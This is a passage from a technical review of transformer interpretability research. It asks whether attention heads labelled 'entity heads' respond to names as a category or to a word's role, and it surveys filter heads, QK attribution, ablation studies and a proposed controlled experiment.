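The two lists had no items in common, so the saved query can't have matched the first answer itself. But it might have matched a similar item, since a query that encoded "plum" would match "apple" better than "watch". To rule this out, the researchers also took queries from prompts whose lists contained no valid answer. These queries still led the model to the right kind of item in 80% of cases, so they seem to encode the condition rather than an answer.

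Replacing the query of a single head often didn't change the model's answer, because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a mask to find a small set of heads whose queries, when replaced together, make the model choose the item that fits the first question. The mask selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of all heads, mostly in the middle layers. Their individual effects were very unequal. Replacing the query of head 19 in layer 35 alone raised the target item's logit by 3.55, compared with 1.35 for the next most effective head.

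The mask was trained without regard to where the heads attend, so their attention to the matching items is a finding. Baan and colleagues instead labelled heads according to their attention. That approach can miss many heads that intervention identifies. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, identified heads by intervention and compared them with an existing list that ranks heads by where they attend while a model describes comic strips. Of the 32 heads that read the part of the image being described, 23 were in the list's top 100. The top 100 included only three of 18 other heads, most of which link pieces of information to each other, and this is about the number expected by chance.

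### Where filter heads work and where they fail

Sen Sharma and colleagues used questions about types of object, such as fruit or vehicles, to choose the 79 heads, and then tested them under other conditions. The table shows how often replacing the heads' queries made the model prefer the target item to every other item in the list.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
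| The country a landmark is in | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The scores for landmarks and nationality rose to 67% and 63% when the prompt first told the model to recall the relevant facts. This suggests that the heads rely on information that earlier layers have added at each item. The heads fail on rhymes, and their attention shows no clear selection for questions about spelling or alphabetical order, so the conditions they handle seem to be about meaning.

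The profession prompts separate role from surface category fairly well. One lists Neymar, Hillary Clinton and Clint Eastwood, and the model has to name the actor. A named-entity tagger would mark all three as persons, so their category can't explain why the heads select Eastwood. In the object prompts, the heads select words like "peach", which a tagger wouldn't mark at all. Being a name is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for selection. Each selected item is the answer the model is about to give, so the evidence from filter heads favours role, in the sense of upcoming output.

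However, the heads identify this role using information about each item's type. In a further experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the saved queries and also swapped the keys of two items, the one that fitted the saved condition and an unrelated one. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. Evidently, the key carries the item's type and the query carries the required type, so "Peach" is marked as the answer only when the query is for fruit.

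A filter head could therefore look like an entity head on some datasets. If every question asked for a person, the head would always attend to people's names. The effect would be weaker in news summaries, where the next thing to write is often a person, a place or an organisation. The same head could attend to "lion" in the zoo article, by the same mechanism, if its query at that point were for an animal.

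Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for these types inside the queries and keys of filter heads in a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each category, they compared the keys $k$ of items that match the query $q$ with the keys of items that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{\top}\mid \text{no match}\right]$$

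Each average is a matrix that records which components of the query and the key tend to be large together. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part that depends on the match. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, this part reduced to a single direction per category.

The keys for 13 categories formed clear clusters, with male and female names in one group, countries, states and cities in another, and animals and birds in a third. So the keys of these heads contain something close to a tagger's categories. Because the keys distinguish names from animals, a head whose query always matched names would not be expected to attend preferentially to "lion".

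The categories don't account for all of the attention. When Lee and colleagues exchanged these components between the keys of two items, much, but not all, of the attention moved from one item to the other. Other heads in the same model also use order. In prompts that place objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds the jam, nine heads matched the box partly by the identity of the jam and partly by its position in the sequence. Changing either component moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Position in a sequence is neither a surface category nor a role in the text. The method can also find only the properties that researchers choose to compare.

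### Six tasks and two ways to filter

Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the search for filter heads in six tasks. They then blocked these heads from bringing information to the last position from any token except the start-of-text token. They measured how often the model still answered correctly, using only prompts it had answered correctly before the heads were blocked.

| Task | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
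|---|---|---|---|
| Name the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Choose its letter from a multiple-choice list | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Name the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Name the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a matching item | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model depends heavily on filter heads to select an item, but hardly at all to count items or check whether one exists. The heads found in one selection task generally also worked in the others, though those from the multiple-choice task transferred less well. The saved queries did not transfer as well as the heads. Queries from the "first" and "last" tasks worked poorly elsewhere, possibly because they combine the condition with an instruction about order.

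Changing the language made little difference. In Google's Gemma-27B, where the researchers repeated the main experiments, queries from English prompts worked in 85% of Thai prompts. But when the question came before the list in Llama-70B, replacing the queries had almost no effect. With the question first, the model can check each item against the condition as it processes the list, store the result at that item, and retrieve the matching item at the end.

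The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the items' vectors with vectors for the same words in a neutral text, which removes any such marks. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. When they transferred a mark to a different item, the model tended to choose that item instead.

So for the same task, the model records a word's role at the word itself if the question comes first, but if the question comes last, the role exists only in the match between query and key. A news summariser resembles the question-first case because it always has the same task. Its encoder could mark the important words in an article before the decoder writes anything, and a decoder head could then find "lion" by that mark. No one has looked for such marks in the summariser that Baan and colleagues studied.

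Filter heads also occur in smaller Llama and Gemma models, but transfer less well between tasks. All the main tests used short lists with very similar wording. In an article, a head would have to select relevant words from many more candidates and without an explicit question.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Studying heads on ordinary text requires a way to find out what they match without choosing the matching condition in advance. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called QK attribution, developed for models from Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work.

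The method depends on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector at each position as a sum of a small number of features. A feature is a direction that researchers label according to the texts in which it is active, such as "Zambia" or "correct answer". If $a_{i,m}$ is the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, and $d_m$ is its direction, the vector becomes

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{i,m}\,d_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

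where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features fail to capture. Substituting this into the attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ gives

$$x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j = \sum_m\sum_n a_{i,m}\,a_{j,n}\left(d_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_n\right) + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

apart from the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, with one on the query side and one on the key side. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contribute most to the score.

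If a protagonist's name has two active features, "name" and "main character", and their terms add 0.5 and 2.0 to the score, the head responds to both category and role, but mostly to role. A breakdown by feature can describe this mixture, which a single label cannot.

Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, track both surface category and role. In one prompt, someone recalls visits to Aunt Sally and then says "Aunt" again, and the model continues with "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward match it both as a name of any kind and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead.

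In a similar prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, general name features on the key side also matched the constant $b$ on the query side. Since $b$ is the same in every text, this part of the score favours names regardless of what the next prediction requires. This is the clearest evidence for a category preference in any of these heads, but it is only one of several contributions to the score. Kamath and colleagues also warn that their labels describe what a head does on one prompt, which may not be its usual behaviour.

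QK attribution also explains the scores rather than the attention weights, which depend on the scores at other positions too.

### The answer selection head

Kamath and colleagues also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. A small group of heads selected the right option by matching a "correct answer" feature at that option. Part of this match came from a constant on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. The match was stronger when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question.

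In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of these heads on a broad range of texts. HeadVis is a visualisation tool that shows where a head attends across a dataset and can split individual attention scores into pairs of features. The examples in which this head was most active included no multiple-choice questions. The head was active in other settings, such as sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers.

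In these examples, the key contains a feature that marks some content as relevant, and the query contains a feature indicating that the model is about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copies the content. Luger and colleagues conclude that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying which entity the model is about to mention. "Entity" is broader here than in named-entity tagging, since the head can select the letter of an answer.

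This account strongly favours role over surface category, where role means being part of the model's upcoming output. A similar head in a summariser could look like an entity head on most news articles.

It is less certain whether the head does only one thing. The features differ in each setting, and the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have many separate functions that follow the same pattern.

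Luger and colleagues looked for such a division in two ways. They first used principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. They then multiplied the "correct answer" feature and other features by the head's key matrix and compared the results. The features closest to "correct answer" were other marks of relevance. These features are nearly at right angles in the model's own vectors, but the key matrix brings them close together, which suggests that the head treats them as similar.

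The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they "aren't fully convinced". They examined only a few examples and lack a description precise enough to test on every text. Without an independent way to decide what counts as relevant, almost any word the head attends to could be called relevant.

By contrast, Luger and colleagues found three separate behaviours in a head in an early layer. Earlier research had labelled it a line-width head because it helps the model count the characters in a line of text.

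- From one line break, it attends to an earlier line break.
- In a long word that the model splits into pieces, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- In a year like 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from the second piece to the first.

The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and they cover most of the examples the researchers examined, but the descriptions miss some details. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

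Heads that link the pieces of words could distort a search for entity heads, because they would attend to rare names for reasons unrelated to category or role.

### A head that attends to the exception

Luger and colleagues also studied a head in Haiku's middle layers whose top attended tokens are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. From that list alone, one would naturally call it an entity head or a location head.

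The head's selection among names was harder to explain. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a player for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

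They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ranked the cities at random would do this about 20% of the time.

The explanation lies in how the head's queries and keys relate. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted each set's average from its vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between the queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

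| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities, before the head's query and key matrices | +0.17 |

A country and its cities are therefore somewhat similar in the model's own vectors, but the head reverses the relationship. The query barely matches foreign cities and is strongly opposed to the country's own cities. Luger and colleagues call this opposition same-set suppression.

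Suppression is enough to direct attention elsewhere because the weights have to sum to 1. If each of the four domestic cities had a score of −2 and the foreign city had a score of 0, the foreign city would get 65% of the attention shared among the five. A head can therefore put a large weight on a word because it suppresses the alternatives.

Luger and colleagues raise a related possibility that could explain the zoo article. A head could attend to one kind of word if the text contains any, and otherwise to another kind, by giving the first kind higher scores. Such a head might prefer names and fall back on the main common noun in an article with hardly any names. They want to know how often heads work this way, but so far they have examined only one pair of positions at a time, which can't reveal competition between keys.

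Neither entity role nor surface category explains the results for the 185 sentences well. All five cities belong to the same surface category, so category doesn't explain why one of them stands out. Role doesn't explain this well either, because being the exception doesn't give a city a role in an event or make it the text's topic or the next word. The head responds to a relationship between two places. Category might still help determine which words the head responds to, since the top tokens are mostly names.

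Same-set suppression also explains only part of the head's behaviour. Some examples from ordinary texts had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region even though none of them was an exception.

### The word "a" and the country it stood for

One of these puzzling examples was a text about a trip to Zambia. At "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 0.87 of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A tagger would leave "a" unmarked, and it has no obvious connection with Ivory Coast.

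QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the attention score came from a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and one for Zambia in the key. The text had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer attends from "a" back to that name, and its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head matches. The position of "a" therefore already contains information about Zambia when the later head computes its keys.

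To test this, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a".

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Same-set suppression predicts the drop for Zambia and Lusaka, because the query and the key then concern the same country. But the median for the other countries is less than a third of the original figure, so something else about Ivory Coast must also matter. The example also differs from the test sentences in that the country that doesn't fit is the one attending. In the test sentences, a country attended to the city that didn't fit.

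The replacements test only the later head. The evidence about the earlier head comes from where it attends and what its OV circuit writes. Removing the earlier head's contribution to "a" would show directly whether the later head depends on it.

This case shows a basic problem with tag-based metrics, which rely on the assumption that a head uses information about the tokens it attends to. At "Ivory", at least 87% of the attention counts as attention to something other than a name, although much of the match depends on information copied from a name. A metric like NEP would therefore underestimate how much the head uses names here. It could also overestimate a head's use of names if the head attended to a name for other information that earlier heads had stored there.

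The problem applies in principle to every cross-attention head in the summariser, because the keys come from the top of a four-layer encoder. The position of "lion" might contain information that the encoder copied from "Dierenrijk", the name of the zoo. A head that matched only information about names could then attend to "lion" while giving the name little weight. Comparing the weights on "lion" and on the names therefore can't rule out the category reading unless we also know what information the head matched at each position.

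Nobody knows how common such cases are. Luger and colleagues describe one in detail, but they say that attention to individual tokens is typically harder to interpret in middle layers than in early ones. This fits the explanation, since more heads have moved information around by the middle layers.

Token lists are becoming much easier to obtain than feature-level evidence. In June 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia made HeadVis available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Each head's page lists the tokens it attends from and to most. According to the documentation for *headvis*, the code Anthropic released, all the standard measures of a head come from attention alone, whereas QK attribution requires a separately trained set of features. Lin and Chanin also list 14 such sets that Neuronpedia had recently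 added, but each covers only one layer of one model.

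## What a head's label says about its effect on the output

Metrics such as NEP describe where a head attends, but it is easy to take the label "entity head" as a claim about what the head does for the model. Getting from "this head attends to names" to "the model uses this head to handle names" takes three further premises:

- A large attention weight on a name means that the name contributes a lot to what the head writes.
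- The output depends on what the head writes, so the model would handle names worse without it.
- No other head does the same job, so the job belongs to this head in particular.

If two heads do the same job, removing one may not change the output, so a removal test can miss a head that the model uses.

### Weight and contribution

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the actual ones irrelevant. The dispute left researchers with a distinction between explanations that seem plausible to people and explanations that are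 faithful to how the model works. A heatmap that highlights names is plausible because people expect names to matter in the news, but only an intervention can show whether it is faithful.

Even within one head, weight and contribution can come apart. The head multiplies each weight by a vector before adding up the results, and these vectors differ in length. The contribution of token $j$ to the head's output at position $i$ has the size

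$$\alpha_{i,j}\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j\rVert$$

If a head gives "Dierenrijk" a weight of 0.6 and "barrel" a weight of 0.2, but their vectors have lengths 1 and 5, then "barrel" contributes 1.0 to the head's output and "Dierenrijk" only 0.6. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues accounted for vector length in BERT and found that special tokens contribute less than their large weights suggest. NEP uses only the weights. A version corrected for vector length would measure how much names contribute to the head's output, but not whether this makes the model more likely to output those names.

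Attention to a name can in fact make it less likely. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested this kind of effect by setting a head's attention to a chosen level. To give a set $Y$ of tokens a total weight of $C$, they replace the score of each token in the set with

$$\tilde{h} = \log\left(\frac{C}{|Y|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin Y} e^{h_k}\right)$$

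where $h_k$ are the scores of the other tokens, which stay as they were.

Maka and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object task with EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual model that picks the right name in 99.9% of prompts. The gap between the two names' logits is normally 5.26. It grew most, by more than 57%, when they made one head give 99% of its attention to the wrong name just before the answer. They don't explain this result, but a head that suppresses whatever it attends to, like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, would produce it. Heads that already attended strongly to a name generally didn't widen the gap when made to attend to it even more.

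### Removing heads from the summariser

Baan and colleagues switched off their summariser's heads one at a time and compared ROUGE-1 scores over 1,000 summaries. Only switching off the copy head made a statistically significant difference. That head is a special case because its attention weights directly determine which words the model copies. Unless the copy head is also one of the heads that look specialised for names, switching off any one of those heads made no significant difference.

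The researchers then removed many heads together, using a method from Voita and colleagues. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, and trained the model with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. At $\lambda = 3$, the model lost 20 of its 32 encoder heads and 14 of its 32 cross-attention heads, but its ROUGE-1 score fell by only 0.09 points. The location head was among those lost. All the heads that attend to neighbouring positions survived and made up almost half of the remaining heads.

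Baan and colleagues also tried to make the heads easier to interpret. A softmax leaves some weight on every token, so even a specialised head spreads attention over unrelated words. They replaced it with sparsemax, which chooses the weights that lie closest to the raw scores $z$:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\text{argmin}}\;\lVert p - z\rVert^2$$

where $p$ can be any list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Many of the resulting weights are exactly zero. For "lion", "barrel" and "the" with scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax gives all the weight to "lion", whereas a softmax gives it only 0.67.

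Replacing softmax with sparsemax in the copy head cut the ROUGE score roughly in half, so the researchers kept softmax in the decoder's top layer and used sparsemax everywhere else.

| Version of the summariser | Heads pruned, out of 64 | ROUGE-1 | Heads that matter significantly on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 38.76 | 1 (the copy head) |
| Original, pruned | 34 | 38.67 | 6 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 38.51 | 9 |
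| Sparsemax, pruned | 43 | 38.45 | Not reported |

With sparsemax, the heads scored higher on both NEP and POS-KL, and more of them mattered individually, yet the model needed even fewer heads than before. Pruning removed most of the heads that specialised in names or parts of speech, while one of the few remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the".

The higher NEP may be weak evidence about the heads themselves, because sparsemax moves weight towards the tokens with the highest scores. If those tokens are names, NEP rises even when the head matches what it matched before.

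### Why a useful head can look dispensable

The pruning experiment shows that a summariser can work without the location head, but the original one may still have used it. The other heads kept learning while the gates closed, so they could have taken over its function. Some of them still favoured names, since NEP in the pruned model was about as high as before. The number of heads that mattered individually rose from one to six, as one would expect if heads had previously compensated for each other.

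Heads can also take over from one another without any training. When Wang and colleagues removed name movers from GPT-2 small, backup heads copied the name instead. Suppose a name mover raises the correct name's logit by 2, and a backup raises it by 1.9 but only when the name mover is removed. Removing the name mover would lower the logit by only 0.1, although it contributes the full 2 in a normal run. Kadem and Zheng point out that backups can make a model look redundant when it isn't in normal operation. They also describe the opposite error, in which ablation can put a model into states that never otherwise occur, and the output may suffer for that reason rather than because the head was doing anything relevant.

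ROUGE may also be too coarse to detect errors in names. If a summary and its human-written counterpart both have 56 words, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by at most about 1.8 points. The pruned model's loss of 0.09 points could therefore mean one additional wrong name in every 20 summaries, or more if the model improved on other words. Baan and colleagues didn't count how many names or places the summaries got right.

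In translation, for example, such scores missed a small improvement when Maka and colleagues trained one head of EuroLLM to attend more to the earlier word that determines a German pronoun. The model's accuracy at choosing the right pronoun rose by 2.72 percentage points, from 83.14%. But BLEU, which like ROUGE counts matching words, fell from 21.41 to 21.33 on ordinary subtitles, and COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, fell from 0.7862 to 0.7857.

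### A preference for names that no single head carries

Khan and colleagues found a case where both redundancy and an insensitive measure would have hidden a large effect. Their model, Laya, chooses between options such as "billing" and "technical". Each option has a name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token placed before them. The names are ordinary words that a named-entity tagger would not mark, so the study is about how attention relates to effect in general, not about entity heads.

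To test whether Laya follows the names or the descriptions, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. A version they had fine-tuned on synthetic questions followed the moved name 75.0% of the time. They then tried to reduce this preference by either replacing the outputs of individual heads with averages or blocking attention from the markers to the names.

| Intervention | Follows the moved name | Accuracy with names in their usual place |
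|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Most influential head removed | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| 20 most influential heads removed | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Attention from markers to names blocked in layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |

No single head made much difference, but attention to names in four of the model's 28 layers accounted for most of the preference. This effect didn't show up in ordinary accuracy, because the name and the description normally agree and the model can answer from the description alone. Anyone who removed heads one at a time and measured only ordinary accuracy would have concluded that attention to names had no effect. The experiments on the summariser have much the same design, but measure ROUGE instead of accuracy.

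Khan and colleagues also list the 20 heads whose removal most reduced the moved name's lead in score. The attention figures below cover only attention from an option's marker to that option's name.

| Head | Reduction in the name's lead (logits) | Attention from marker to name |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 3 | 3.81 | 71.8% |
| Layer 15, head 4 | 3.70 | 0.0% |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 2.62 | 0.0% |
| Layer 12, head 8 | 2.37 | 0.4% |
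| Layer 13, head 4 | 2.18 | 51.3% |

Of the 20 heads, 16 give the name less than 2.5% of their attention. Head 1 in layer 16 attends to it most, at 74.8%, but isn't among the 20. Labelling heads by their attention from the markers would therefore have missed most of the influential heads and picked out one with a smaller effect.

The other 16 heads could still process a name at other positions before a later head carries it to the marker, which seems plausible for a head in layer 0. The ranking is also uncertain, because it is based on only 80 questions, and Khan and colleagues regard the effects of single heads on the model's choices as within noise. The comparison between one head and a whole group of attention links is much more certain.

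### Giving labelled heads the wrong information

When a head is removed, a backup head might take over its function. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, instead made heads attend to the wrong word. They studied four heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had labelled subject-verb heads because, at a verb, each head's largest attention weight fell on the verb's subject clearly more often than position alone would predict.

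One of the 48 test sentences begins "The flower by the bed is". The researchers forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "bed". If these heads determine what GPT-2 treats as the subject, the model should then prefer "made", which fits a bed, to "blooming", which fits a flower. Let $P$ be the probability of "blooming" when these are the only two choices. The model's preference for the true subject is

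$$\sigma = \frac{P(\text{full sentence}) - P(\text{“The bed is”})}{P(\text{“The flower is”}) - P(\text{“The bed is”})}$$

$\sigma$ is 1 when the model treats the sentence as if the flower were its only noun, and 0 when it treats the sentence as if the bed were. On average, $\sigma$ fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the heads had some influence, but GPT-2 still favoured the flower.

The researchers also compared the four heads with random sets of four, measuring how much the predictions changed when they switched the heads' attention from the subject to the other noun. On the measure based on pairs like "blooming" and "made", random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, too many to rule out chance at the usual 5% threshold. On a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, they did so in 3.5%. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network also carry information about the subject,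 or that these heads had more influence earlier in training. The study used 48 sentences of one type, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Being the subject of a verb is a grammatical role, not a surface category. Even if researchers showed that an entity head attends to words because of their role, we still wouldn't know how that attention affects the output.

Maka and colleagues found a similar gap in translation. They distinguish three things that people can mean by a head's function:

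- The head attends to something.
- Performance drops when the head attends to it less.
- Performance improves when the head attends to it more.

NEP measures only whether a head attends to names. In EuroLLM 1.7B, head 9 in layer 24 attends strongly from an ambiguous auxiliary verb to the earlier word that determines its translation. When the researchers set this attention to levels between 1% and 99%, accuracy didn't change significantly at any level. They suspect that other heads supply the same information, but they didn't test this by removing those heads as well.

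### Labelling heads by what they write

Labels based on a head's output have been better at predicting its effect on the model's output. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Mistral-7B that write country names.

1. They ran the model on trivia questions and averaged each head's output over the tokens of each question.
2. From a list of country names, they picked the one whose vector in the model's output vocabulary best matched the head's outputs across all the questions.
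3. They found the best fit with that vector, picked another name to match what remained, and repeated this, typically 50 times.
4. They scored the head by how much of the variation in its outputs the chosen names explained.

Reversing the sign of the outputs of the 8 highest-scoring heads, 0.8% of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country. Its performance on other questions declined more slowly, and reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. A simpler method, which selected heads by the average logit they gave to country names, found heads that mattered equally for both kinds of question.

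The same approach worked for other kinds of words. Reversing 32 heads selected for toxic words reduced the number of toxic responses to 49% of its original level on one benchmark and 66% on another. In LLaVA, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads selected for colours changed "a pink sweater" to "a sweater" in one caption.

Country names are named entities, so these results come closer than any attention score to showing that a model uses particular heads to produce names. But reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If a head normally adds 1 to a country's logit, removing it lowers the logit by 1 and reversing it lowers the logit by 2. So although the experiment shows that these heads can change the answer, the model might still answer correctly without them.

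It also doesn't show where the heads attend. A head that attends to "Vienna" and writes "Austria" would count as a country head here, and so would a head that copies "Austria" from the question. The groups of words that a head writes also don't always match a tagger's types. For a head that Basile and colleagues link to politics, the five most characteristic tokens were "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". All five relate to politics, but only three are surnames.

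### Which claims a tag-based label supports

A label such as "entity head" is a sound description if it is reported with the head's NEP and the baseline. Those figures would remain true even if the head had no effect on any summary.

The label also supports a limited prediction. Baan and colleagues chose their articles at random, so another thousand from the same dataset should give a similar average. Individual articles are less predictable, and the average is of little use for other kinds of text. The label also does not carry over to the head in the same position in another trained model.

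A head's label is only a hypothesis about its effect on the output. No one has shown that the summariser needs its location head to get places right, but the ablations don't rule out that it uses the head for this, because other heads could compensate and ROUGE could miss the errors. Attention may still help researchers decide where to intervene. When Khan and colleagues compared groups of four neighbouring layers, blocking attention to names tended to have a larger effect in groups where the markers attended to names more (correlation 0.73). But there were only 13 groups, which overlapped and came from one model, and the correlation disappeared when they compared individual heads.

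## Experiments that could separate role from category

No published study seems to have taken a head labelled as an entity head and varied naming and role independently. The closest thing is a prompt proposed by an AI agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the agent heads from known circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, and let it design experiments to find out what each head does. It proposed the prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". This has the same structure as the task's John and Mary prompts, but the answer, "the client", isn't a name.

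Haklay and colleagues present this prompt as an example of how the agent plans, not as a finding about a head. It also changes two things at once, because John and Mary are people and a company isn't. If a name mover failed on it, either difference could be the reason. A prompt about a waiter and a customer would avoid this problem, since both are people.

The experiments proposed below would apply the same idea to entity heads. Their attention values are invented.

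### A two-by-two test

The test could use short news stories about two animals, one that gets into trouble and one that watches. Each story has four versions.

| | Protagonist | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Named | "Then Leo got stuck while the tiger watched" | "Then Leo watched while the tiger got stuck" |
| Unnamed | "The lion got stuck while the tiger watched" | "The lion watched while the tiger got stuck" |

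The target word, "Leo" or "lion", always comes second, and swapping the verbs changes its role but not its position. The rest of the story follows the same scheme and mentions both animals equally often. Both are animate in every version.

An experiment that compares a name such as "Leo" with a common noun such as "lion" should use words that are about equally common and have the same number of word pieces. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, put 800 words into 150 questions and measured how much each word changed a model's answers. Rare words and words with specific meanings generally changed the answers more, even among words with the same number of pieces. A famous name like "Newton" had more influence than a common name. A head that attends more to such informative words could attend more to "Newton" than to "lion"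 without responding to names as such, so ordinary first names are a better choice.

Words that are both surnames and common nouns allow an even closer match. In lower case, "then baker fell" and "the baker fell" contain the same target token, and only the word before it shows whether it is a name. But a head that recognises typical names might not respond to "baker", so the stories should include both typical names and ambiguous ones.

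Let $a_{NP}$ be the average weight on a named protagonist, $a_{NB}$ on a named bystander, and $a_{UP}$ and $a_{UB}$ on their unnamed counterparts. Then

$$\text{category effect} = \frac{a_{NP}+a_{NB}}{2}-\frac{a_{UP}+a_{UB}}{2}$$

$$\text{role effect} = \frac{a_{NP}+a_{UP}}{2}-\frac{a_{NB}+a_{UB}}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (a_{NP}-a_{NB})-(a_{UP}-a_{UB})$$

The interaction measures whether role matters more for named animals than for unnamed ones.

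| Invented head | $a_{NP}$ | $a_{NB}$ | $a_{UP}$ | $a_{UB}$ | Category | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours names | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Favours protagonists | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Needs a named protagonist | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Accepts a name or a protagonist | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.20 |

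All four heads give a named protagonist an attention weight of 0.30, so they would be hard to tell apart on most news articles. The last two also have the same category and role effects, but only one of them attends to an unnamed lion.

The softmax can create an interaction by itself. Suppose being a name and being the protagonist each add 1.5 to a word's score. If an unnamed bystander contributes 1 to the softmax's total and all other words contribute 15, the weight is 0.57 for a named protagonist, 0.23 for a named bystander or an unnamed protagonist, and 0.06 for an unnamed bystander. The interaction is 0.17, even though the two properties have additive effects on the scores. Converting each weight $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ before calculating the effects removes this distortion if the other words contribute the same total in all four versions.

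To keep the query the same, the summariser would also have to start from the same summary text each time, such as "at a zoo in the netherlands,". Measuring the attention weights again after "got stuck in a", where the next word should be "barrel", would help distinguish attention to the topic from attention to upcoming output.

The number of stories needed to detect a role effect of 0.02 depends on how much the effect varies between stories. If its standard deviation across stories were 0.10, its standard error would be 0.022 with 20 stories and 0.007 with 200, so the effect could be distinguished from zero only with the larger set.

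Researchers should also choose the head on one set of stories and test it on another, because a head picked for its high score may owe part of that score to chance. Khan and colleagues took this precaution when they selected parts of Laya for testing. They also wrote down their predictions in advance, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. For example, they expected the model to take in option names in the first third of its layers, but it did so in the middle. Researchers who interpret a pattern only after seeing it could easily find a reason why it was inevitable.

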